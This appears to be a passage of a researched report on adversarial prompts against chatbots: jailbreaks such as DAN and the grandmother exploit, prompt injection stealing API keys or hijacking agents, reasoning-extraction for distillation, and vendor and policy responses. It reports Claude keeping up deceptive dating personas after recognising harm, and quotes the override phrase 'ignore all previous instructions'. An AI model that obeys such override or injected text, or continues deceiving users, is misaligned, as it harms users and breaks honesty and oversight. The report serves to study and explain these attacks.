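A user can also look for a model with fewer safeguards. A researcher planning experiments on avian influenza worked for weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because filters blocked this kind of work on stronger models. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. The biology platform avoided refusals by sending sensitive questions to other companies' models. Its developers wrote a test to check that questions Claude would normally reject did not reach it. They told Claude that this software would reduce excessive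 refusals, and Claude wrote much of it.

### When there was no refusal to get round

In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed everyone on the service was human. The studio's system prompt looked like an ordinary one for role-play or a companion app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when a user disclosed a serious illness, but continued the conversation.

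The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, since Claude couldn't do either. The studio deceived its users, but it didn't need to deceive Claude with a clever pretext in the system prompt. No single conversation showed how the studio made its money or that it had told users the service was fully human.

A Russian procurement manager had Claude draft emails to suppliers that concealed who would receive the goods, and write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way to evade European trade controls. Anthropic says this kind of misuse is hard to detect because each quotation request or tender document looks ordinary. Another user, in Bangladesh, used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to have Claude invent headlines and stories in fixed batches. The user rotated through 29 accounts to avoid Anthropic's limits and detection, but Anthropic does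 not mention any trick in the prompts.

In two cases involving toxins, Anthropic's biological filter let most of the work through because it was designed to block information that would help a novice make a known biological weapon. These researchers were instead studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. It concludes that a filter can't separate beneficial uses from harmful ones when the user's intent is unclear, and it favours giving such abilities only to users it has vetted. The question about cleaning products raises the same problem, but the knowledge involved here is far more dangerous.

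### Prompt injection as a way to steal access

Some criminals depend on adversarial prompts, especially when they attack AI companies. One Russian-speaking group, which had previously broken into hotel booking systems, planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing environment. The instructions caused the environment to expose its API keys, the secret codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The group then used the stolen keys to run its attacks.

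Within about four days, it had attacked roughly thirty AI companies with similar techniques. According to Anthropic, the group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to several models. A plain request for the keys would presumably have failed, so these attacks are clearer examples of damage from adversarial prompts than most of the misuse above.

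IT-Administrator describes DUSTMAKER, malware that uses prompt injection to make coding assistants run commands in the background. It hides in folders that programming tools use, including one for Claude.

### Xanthorox and the trade in access

People who can't write a jailbreak, or don't want to use their own account, can use a ready-made service like those on FlowGPT in 2023. Xanthorox, a more recent service, was advertised as a private, custom-built AI that could write malware, ransomware and phishing messages, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, joined together with open-source software.

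Google describes Xanthorox as relying on jailbroken commercial models, though it doesn't publish the prompts or say how often they worked. The case shows why a criminal product's advertising is poor evidence that the product runs on a new, unrestricted model. Google says such sellers struggle to develop their own models, so they depend on vendors that can ban them. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it could connect to Xanthorox.

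Attackers need a supply of accounts or API keys to keep going after a ban. Google's May report describes software that registers accounts automatically, and tools that combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. Combining accounts spreads the cost and can make one person's activity harder to see. Stolen keys can also hide an attacker, since the activity appears to come from the legitimate owner.

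The buyers can become victims too. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors may want a model's abilities more than any particular answer. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". The method is common and legitimate, and Google offers its cloud customers tools for it. It becomes illicit when somebody collects a model's outputs at scale against the vendor's terms.

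The adversarial part of such a campaign is often an instruction, added to an ordinary question, that tells the model to reveal its private reasoning. That reasoning gives the student model worked examples to imitate. Vendors usually show users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to make copying harder.

Google's February report describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that told Gemini to reason in the same language as the user's question. Google believes this harmless-looking instruction was meant to draw out the full reasoning and reproduce Gemini's abilities in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes extraction attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world, and saw none from the state hacking groups it tracks.

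Anthropic reports much larger campaigns by Chinese AI companies. The largest came from people affiliated with Alibaba, who added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

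| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages assume that "May to July" means all 92 days. The campaign Google described involved about 100,000 exchanges, which would take about an hour and a half at Alibaba's average rate.

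These totals are not counts of jailbreak prompts. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. Those customers thought they were asking a Chinese model ordinary questions and had no intention of attacking Claude. Some of the requests contained passwords, surveillance footage or other sensitive information.

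Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic had hidden. Claude's software interface returned a coded reference to the reasoning so Claude could use it later in the conversation. The companies saved this reference and, in a new conversation, got Claude to turn the reference back into readable text. Others asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into another language.

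One company tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. A low success rate across techniques gives a vendor little protection if an attacker can find one that works and repeat it millions of times.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but outsiders can't check them against the original conversations, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much any student model improved, though distillation produced substantial gains in Anthropic's experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic also found that a student could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly mentioned those subjects, and the teacher's safeguards don't carry over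 to the student.

Google considers extraction a risk mainly to model developers, not to the average user. Anthropic has responded with classifiers and identity checks, and has stopped new accounts from editing the text before Claude's reasoning. Such edits are a common way to make the model reveal its reasoning. Stronger safeguards on one model can also push an attacker towards another. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, but gave up after the model's safeguards interfered. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

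## Why has the public paid attention, and to what?

Hobbyists, not criminals, wrote most of the adversarial prompts that became famous. People shared the early ones mainly because they were funny and because they showed a company losing control of its product. Later stories were more often about stolen accounts and private data, because companies had given chatbots access to users' accounts and data. Instructions for making explosives have been in the news throughout.

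### "Do Anything Now"

The DAN persona came from Reddit's ChatGPT forum in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits it to a 22-year-old student called Walker, who posted as "walkerspider". According to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of internet jokes, another user posted the first guide to DAN on 15 December. But the title of that post, "The Human version of DAN", suggests a version already existed.

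Walker had seen other people making "evil" versions of ChatGPT and wanted a neutral one. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that he spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt and thought OpenAI's restrictions were also blocking things they shouldn't. His post rose to the top of the forum but got little notice elsewhere. Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. They suspected that OpenAI had intervened, and they posted reworded versions numbered like software releases.

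A user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 on 4 February 2023, and it made the persona famous. Under its rules, ChatGPT started with 35 tokens, lost four for each refusal and would die when it had none left. Users couldn't carry out this threat, but many reported that it brought ChatGPT back into character. The Washington Post explained that ChatGPT acted frightened and complied only because that is a plausible reply to a death threat.

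The next day, a Twitter user named Justine Moore described DAN 5.0 in a post that got almost 7,300 likes within a day. Ten days earlier, a French user had recommended DAN as a way around ChatGPT's "woke" censorship and got nine likes. Moore may simply have had more followers, but the new version was also easier to retell, and its cruelty made it more shocking. ChatGPT had also become much better known, with about 100 million users two months after its release. News coverage soon followed, some of it alarmed. Vice reported that people had used role-play to make the chatbot produce slurs and conspiracy theories.

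SessionGloomy told Getahun that writing the prompt was a fun task and a chance to see how popular it would be compared with other people's versions. But Pero's *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* quotes the same user calling jailbreaks a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship". The other DAN authors Getahun interviewed generally agreed that some filters should exist but criticized OpenAI's.

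Some of their complaints were about harmless requests. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes a professor, Mark Riedl, who needed a jailbreak to get ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. Alex Albert, the student who created the website Jailbreak Chat, thought a jailbroken ChatGPT wrote better imitations of Hemingway. Albert also enjoyed the challenge and compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a game.

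OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly accepted the complaint about restrictions. In an interview that Pero quotes, he said people were jailbreaking ChatGPT because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to give them enough control over it.

Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?* suggests that fooling ChatGPT also appealed to people because they had heard it might put them out of work, and tricking it let them feel that humans were still smarter.

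### Bing's secret instructions

On 7 February 2023, while DAN 5.0 was spreading, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot. The next day, Kevin Liu extracted the chatbot's instructions, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The instructions included the internal code name "Sydney", which the chatbot was supposed to keep secret, and a rule to refuse requests for its rules.

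People could find this funny without understanding prompt injection. The leak also let the public read the instructions a large company was using to control its chatbot, some of which were plainly not working. By that Friday, Microsoft seemed to have stopped the chatbot from revealing them (Jones, 2023). Liu suspected that people could still manipulate the chatbot in other ways, since they were still jailbreaking ChatGPT months after its release. He told The Washington Post that many AI safeguards felt "a little tacked-on" to systems that still had dangerous abilities.

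Sydney became more famous later that month, when it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. That story was mainly about how strangely the chatbot behaved in a long conversation, so interest in Sydney isn't a good measure of interest in prompt injection.

### The grandmother and the napalm

The story about the late grandmother spread in April 2023. One of the best-known examples involved Clyde, a chatbot that the chat platform Discord had built on OpenAI's technology. Clyde called the user "dearie", described how to make napalm and sent its love. Kotaku's *People Are Using A ‘Grandma Exploit’ To Break AI* left out the ingredients and called the episode concerning but hard not to laugh at. The joke is easy to repeat without the prompt because it depends on the contrast between a kind old woman and an incendiary weapon.

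Other people took it more seriously. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists it in its monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), says that Clyde gave instructions for methamphetamine and malware as well as napalm. Deseret News, an American newspaper, used what it called the "evil grandma trick" to ask whether anyone could find and fix every such flaw. OpenAI had reportedly said it had fixed this one.

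### Embarrassed companies and unmasked bots

As more businesses put chatbots on their websites, people began to enjoy making them say things the businesses would regret. In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. A month later, a customer of the delivery company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD switched off the part of the chatbot responsible. The answers made good screenshots because each involved a named company, though none of them were dangerous.

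People also used prompt injection to expose automated accounts on social media. By the summer of 2024, users of X were replying to suspected bots with "ignore all previous instructions" and a silly request, often for a poem. An account that had been arguing about politics and then replied with a poem looked very much like a bot. Similar tricks had worked on the remoteli.io bot in 2022, but by 2024 people had more reason to wonder whether they were arguing with a machine.

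This was never a reliable test, because a person could write the poem as a joke and a bot could fail to respond. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* reports that the phrase stopped working on OpenAI's leading models in July 2024, so it became a popular joke at about the time it was becoming less effective.

DAN remained popular as entertainment during this period. According to Know Your Meme, videos of people flirting with a spoken version of DAN spread on TikTok in March 2024.

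### Bombs in the headlines

Fear that models will give out dangerous instructions has persisted while the public's other concerns have changed. When Zou and colleagues published their machine-optimised suffixes in July 2023, The New York Times (2023) illustrated them with a request for a bomb-making tutorial. GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT. In 2025, The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* described a model giving researchers advice on attacking a sports venue.

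Bomb-making instructions are a natural example for journalists because readers immediately see why a chatbot shouldn't provide them. But similar headlines can describe evidence as different as a program's search for odd strings of characters, one hacker's conversation and a planned safety test. These have different implications for how easily an ordinary user could get the same answer.

### When chatbots could act

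Specialists worried about private data long before most of the public did. In early 2023, after Greshake and colleagues showed that a hidden instruction on a web page could make Bing Chat act against its user, Willison called feeding untrusted text to chatbots "a huge recipe for trouble" in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*. The warning became easier to illustrate once ordinary people's accounts were at risk.

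In March 2026, Meta announced an AI assistant to help people with account problems on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that by June, hackers had used it to take over well-known Instagram accounts. The hackers disguised their location to match the account owner's region, then asked the chatbot to change the email address on the account. Messages that the news site 404 Media reviewed suggest that the method had been circulating for months.

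The hackers lied about who they were, but they didn't need an elaborate prompt. They made a request that an account's real owner might make. The story could worry people who had no interest in jailbreaks, because a stranger could take their account even if they had never used the chatbot.

Grok's leak of users' names and messages made news in August 2026. That month, *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reported that white text on a white background, an old trick for fooling search engines, had turned up in an American court filing. In October, *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (Mehrotra, 2026) warned that such prompts could help stalkers spy on their victims.

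### Talking Claude round

Public attention also shifted from strange-looking prompts to ordinary conversation. In May 2026, the security company Mindgard published *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, which describes a conversation of about 25 turns with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mindgard's tester flattered the model and misled it about its own answers. Claude eventually volunteered malicious code and instructions for making an explosive, although the tester reports never asking directly for either.

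Claude had a reputation as one of the safest chatbots, which made its failure more newsworthy. Journalists also wrote that Mindgard had "gaslit" Claude, describing a technical test in terms of psychological abuse. According to the Croatian report *Napad koji ne izgleda kao napad* from Dnevnik.hr, Mindgard told The Verge that its work sometimes felt more like psychology than computer science.

Mindgard shows that the attack worked once but gives no success rate. It blames Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which says the model deserves respectful treatment. But it didn't test the same model without that document, and it had previously got similar offers of illegal material from Grok, which that constitution doesn't cover. Mindgard also sells AI security testing, and it ends its article by telling businesses that they need continuous testing.

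The disclosure did little to build trust in AI companies. Mindgard found the problem on 7 February but didn't email Anthropic until 17 April. It says it received a reply about appealing an account ban, asked Anthropic to pass the report to the right team, and published 18 days after its first email.

Journalists have also written about the people who do this work. The Guardian profiled Valen Tagliabue, who spent much of 2025 testing Claude with Anthropic and specialises in emotional manipulation. LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek article based on that profile, describes him as euphoric after breaking a model's rules and in tears the next day. He says that spending hours manipulating something that talks back affects anyone who isn't a sociopath. LiFO also describes online groups in which some members want to improve safety and others are curious, dislike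 the filters or have darker aims.

### How much attention?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of news coverage of adversarial prompts. The OECD's monitor is an imperfect substitute because it identifies incidents from news articles, so it would miss an attack that no journalist wrote about. It does have an entry for the Bing leak, *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023). Grosse and Ebert's survey asked chatbot users what they had tried, not whether jailbreaks worried them.

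The remaining figures are crude counts of posts, members and contestants. The largest forum figure is for r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had over 229,000 members when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The group David McCarthy runs for sharing jailbreak techniques is much smaller, according to To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), another article that draws on the Guardian's profile.

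| Measure | Figure | Why it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's post about DAN 5.0 | About 7,300 likes and 1.3 million views within a day | It depends on one person's followers, and a view may last a second |
| Know Your Meme's page on DAN | About 66,000 views | The same person can visit repeatedly |
| Albert's newsletter on prompts, April 2023 | Several thousand followers | Albert supplied the figure himself |
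| Members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak | About 13,500 in Shen and colleagues' study, over 229,000 in December 2025 | People can join, lose interest and remain members |
| McCarthy's group | Nearly 9,000 members | It is one group, and some members may never post |
| Entrants to HackAPrompt, according to To Vima | 30,000 in a year | Contests can attract people who mainly want a prize |

The Reddit forum grew about 17-fold, but ChatGPT also grew, from 100 million monthly users in early 2023 to 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Much of the forum's growth could therefore come from more people using chatbots, rather than from chatbot users becoming more interested in jailbreaks.

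The ban also ended the longest-running of these counts. In 2023, Rao and colleagues had named r/ChatGPTJailbreak as one of the forums where the word "jailbreak" caught on. Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with the site's normal operation. PiunikaWeb reports that X was also adding a ban on jailbreaking to its terms, and sees a coordinated effort by the platforms, though similar timing is weak evidence for that. Many of the forum's users moved to Discord, where they may be harder for outsiders to count.

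The trade in jailbreaks is now spread over several sites. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, the researcher Ryan Aliapoulios says that people discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He thinks people use X to promote this activity, but says that this interpretation is subjective. A drop in the number of jailbreaks on one site could just mean that people had moved to another.

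A jailbreak prompt's fame is also a poor guide to how often people use it. In WildChat, the most frequently used of the well-known jailbreak prompts was Narotica, not DAN. Narotica is a sexual role-play prompt that people use repeatedly in private, which gives newspapers much less to write about than a prompt that asks the model to play a grandmother reciting a napalm recipe.

### Did the jokes hide a real flaw?

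Early coverage probably exaggerated the danger. Many DAN prompts told ChatGPT to invent an answer rather than admit that it couldn't give one. SessionGloomy's later version, DAN Heavy, produced what looked like malware but was nonsense, according to Pero. A screenshot of a shocking answer therefore showed that ChatGPT had failed to refuse, but not that the answer could do harm. People also had little reason to post their failed attempts.

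Some readers of the Mindgard story objected that the information was available anyway. In a forum thread titled *Researchers gaslit Claude into giving instructions to build explosives*, one joked about how far people will go to avoid their local library. The objection is fair for facts that are easy to find, but less convincing when a model saves someone a difficult search or, unlike a book, helps them correct their mistakes.

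Smith quotes a researcher who thought breaking the safeguards of the chatbots of the time could do only limited harm, but who wanted more research on models that would act semi-autonomously. A columnist in Il Giornale's *Il nuovo trucco per fregare l'AI?* doesn't care if people work hard to make a chatbot say something forbidden, but he worries about agents with access to files, browsers and company systems.

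Dnevnik.hr argues that the humour of DAN and the grandmother story concealed how serious it was that people could talk these systems out of their safeguards. Companies quickly fixed the obvious versions but not the underlying weakness. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, likewise told Metz in 2023 that she saw mostly "playful hacker behavior", in a tradition that goes back to the people who tricked telephone networks in the 1950s, but expected that others could use the same methods less playfully.

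In one of the jokes from that time, Riedl added white text to his own web page saying that his friends included Roko's Basilisk, an imaginary AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. A day or two later, Bing's chatbot repeated this as a fact about him. A company could use the same method to plant a false claim about a competitor.

The coverage probably overstated what people could do with a chatbot's answers in 2023. But the jokes were good evidence that companies couldn't reliably control their chatbots. That lack of control became more serious when Meta let a chatbot change the email address on an account. SessionGloomy saw little potential for abuse in the near future, and told Pero that the real risk would come when someone jailbroke GPT-5 or a later model.

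## Why have vendors and regulators made it a priority?

In 2023, vendors treated jailbreaks mainly as a way to get text that broke content rules, and OpenAI quietly blocked popular prompts when it updated ChatGPT. By November 2026, Anthropic was offering one model in two versions because it thought the model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons if its safeguards failed.

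Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's view that a jailbreak's consequences depend on what the safeguards were designed to prevent. A trick that made an early chatbot swear matters more if the same kind of safeguard is now supposed to stop a model from writing malware.

### From content rules to severe risks

In September 2023, several AI companies began publishing policies on severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

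In such a policy, a company names the dangers it worries about, sets a level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and tests whether its models have reached that level. The company then has a reason to care more about a jailbreak that gets a model to help with work on a virus than about one that gets it to write an offensive poem.

Vendors also became more open about the problem. Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the networks it has banned. In July 2025, its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. That December, OpenAI said prompt injection might never go away.

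### Reputation

Vendors advertise their safeguards, so a successful jailbreak can embarrass them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside test of prompt injection.

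Public rankings add to the pressure on vendors. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a comparison of models on risks including indirect prompt injection. The company's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the comparison will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### Business customers

Businesses that build on a model depend on its safeguards but don't operate them, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes. Yet the complaints Anthropic has responded to most visibly are about safeguards being too intrusive.

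One complaint was about privacy. To catch misuse, Anthropic by default keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days, which a bank or hospital may not be able to accept. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated checks for misuse still run there, but the customer normally does any human review.

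Customers also objected to false alarms. Fable 5's classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, but most of those interruptions were probably mistakes. If the classifiers interrupt 400 of 10,000 sessions and only one of the 10,000 involves a real attacker, at least 399 of the interruptions are false alarms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic says are just as robust.

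### Biology, cyberattacks and one model in two versions

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) reports that all the forum's member companies name advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their safety policies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, an industry body, in 2023. Biology is the other main worry. In July 2026, OpenAI made its reward programme for biology jailbreaks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

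Anthropic has gone furthest in changing how it releases models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. If Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead. Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles biology requests.

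A classifier can't distinguish a security tester's question about breaking into a network from an attacker's, so Anthropic blocks such questions in Fable and checks who people are before giving them access to Mythos.

In a separate post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aims to block malware and sabotage, along with riskier professional work such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). It also blocks many lower-risk requests as a "safety margin", but tries to allow ordinary tasks such as fixing code. Anthropic does not try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, which it publishes anyway. The disclosure of Bing's system prompt made headlines in 2023.

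### Agents that can do damage

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) links the company's concern about injection to tools that can buy things and use a person's data in other apps. The company had just launched Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. At the launch in October 2025, OpenAI's Dane Stuckey listed several new defences but called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", according to Fortune (2025). Researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent, Fortune reported in December.

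OpenAI responded by training a model to attack Atlas. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration in which the model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained Atlas against such attacks. The company wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that an agent becomes a "higher-value target" as it gets more done.

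OpenAI also compared prompt injection to scams, which people have never eliminated either. The Decoder objects that this shifts responsibility to users. People can learn to recognise a scam, but only the vendor can fix a flaw in how its model handles text. The comparison is reasonable as a prediction that attacks will continue, but it is less fair to users, who may be unable to see the malicious instruction the agent followed.

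### Theft of the model's abilities

Fable 5 launched with classifiers for requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model passes certain requests in each of these areas to a less capable model. Anthropic calls distillation a safety risk because a model copied this way may lack safeguards.

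That concern is real, but Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to prevent copying even without it. Google is more direct and describes extraction as a risk mainly to model developers. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty also covers the exposure of proprietary information, according to SecurityBrief UK.

### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

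The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous, reporting that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was trivial and calls the government's response outsized. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, and Techzine admits it knows little about the specifics. The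 government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of its concern.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The order also gave other vendors a new reason to worry about jailbreaks, since one report had led to a competitor's best product being taken off the market for almost three weeks. Techzine thinks this is why OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages.

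### How serious is a jailbreak?

Neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed way to judge the Amazon report. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
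- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the overall score is zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

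Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a very similar scheme that the Frontier Model Forum published for comment in November 2026. It scores the same four qualities from 0 to 3 and also gives the most weight to capability gain. The Forum advises against relying on it for now.

It is reasonable to consider what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, but that gain depends on everyone else's safeguards. If two vendors sell models that will both write the same malware when jailbroken, each could point to the other and say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, and neither would have to treat the problem as urgent. Judging jailbreaks by this gain also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, because by Anthropic's own account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was about zero.

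### What the bug bounties pay for

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, accepts reports of text that can "reliably hijack" someone else's agent. To qualify, the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Text that works 30% of the time would not qualify, though it could still hijack about 300 of every 1,000 agents that read it.

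OpenAI's safety bug bounty programme generally excludes jailbreaks, according to *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, a guide by the consultancy Generation Digital. OpenAI handles biology jailbreaks through its private programme instead.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found no comparable route at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI (now SpaceXAI), which exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found nowhere to describe a jailbreak's method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

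OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about biological and chemical weapons, but researchers must first sign an agreement not to discuss their findings. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5's cybersecurity jailbreaks is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report, tell other affected vendors and publish the findings after agreeing a date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, because Anthropic set up the open programme after the government intervened. That sequence is consistent with their explanation, but the dangers of publishing also differ, since a software company can fix a vulnerability once it knows about it, while nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon after they are published.

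### Shared lists and tests

*The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) reports that OWASP reordered its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications using data on real incidents and on how companies deploy models. Prompt injection ranks first. Its rank therefore reflects more than publicity, but doesn't show how often attacks happen.

OWASP has also published a 2026 list for agents. Its first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack", in which an attacker changes an agent's goal with malicious text, for example in an email or calendar invitation. According to Aikido, a security company, OWASP recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs.

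MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has built one for jailbreaks. It first grades a model's answers to hazardous requests under normal conditions, then applies various attacks and grades the answers by the same rules. The drop is the "Resilience Gap":

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safety score without attacks} - \text{safety score under attack}$$

All 39 models that MLCommons tested had a gap between their scores with and without an attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* says organisations can use the results to set targets and check whether their defences have improved. Unlike a raw success rate, the gap doesn't count harmful answers the model would give without an attack. But a model that answers every plain harmful request would have no gap, so a buyer has to look at both scores.

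Vendors have also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum announced the agreement among its members in March 2025. Jailbreaks often transfer between models, so sharing information could let several vendors fix a problem that only one has found.

### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to prevent certain kinds of serious harm, whatever the cause. Few of them mention jailbreaks or prompt injection.

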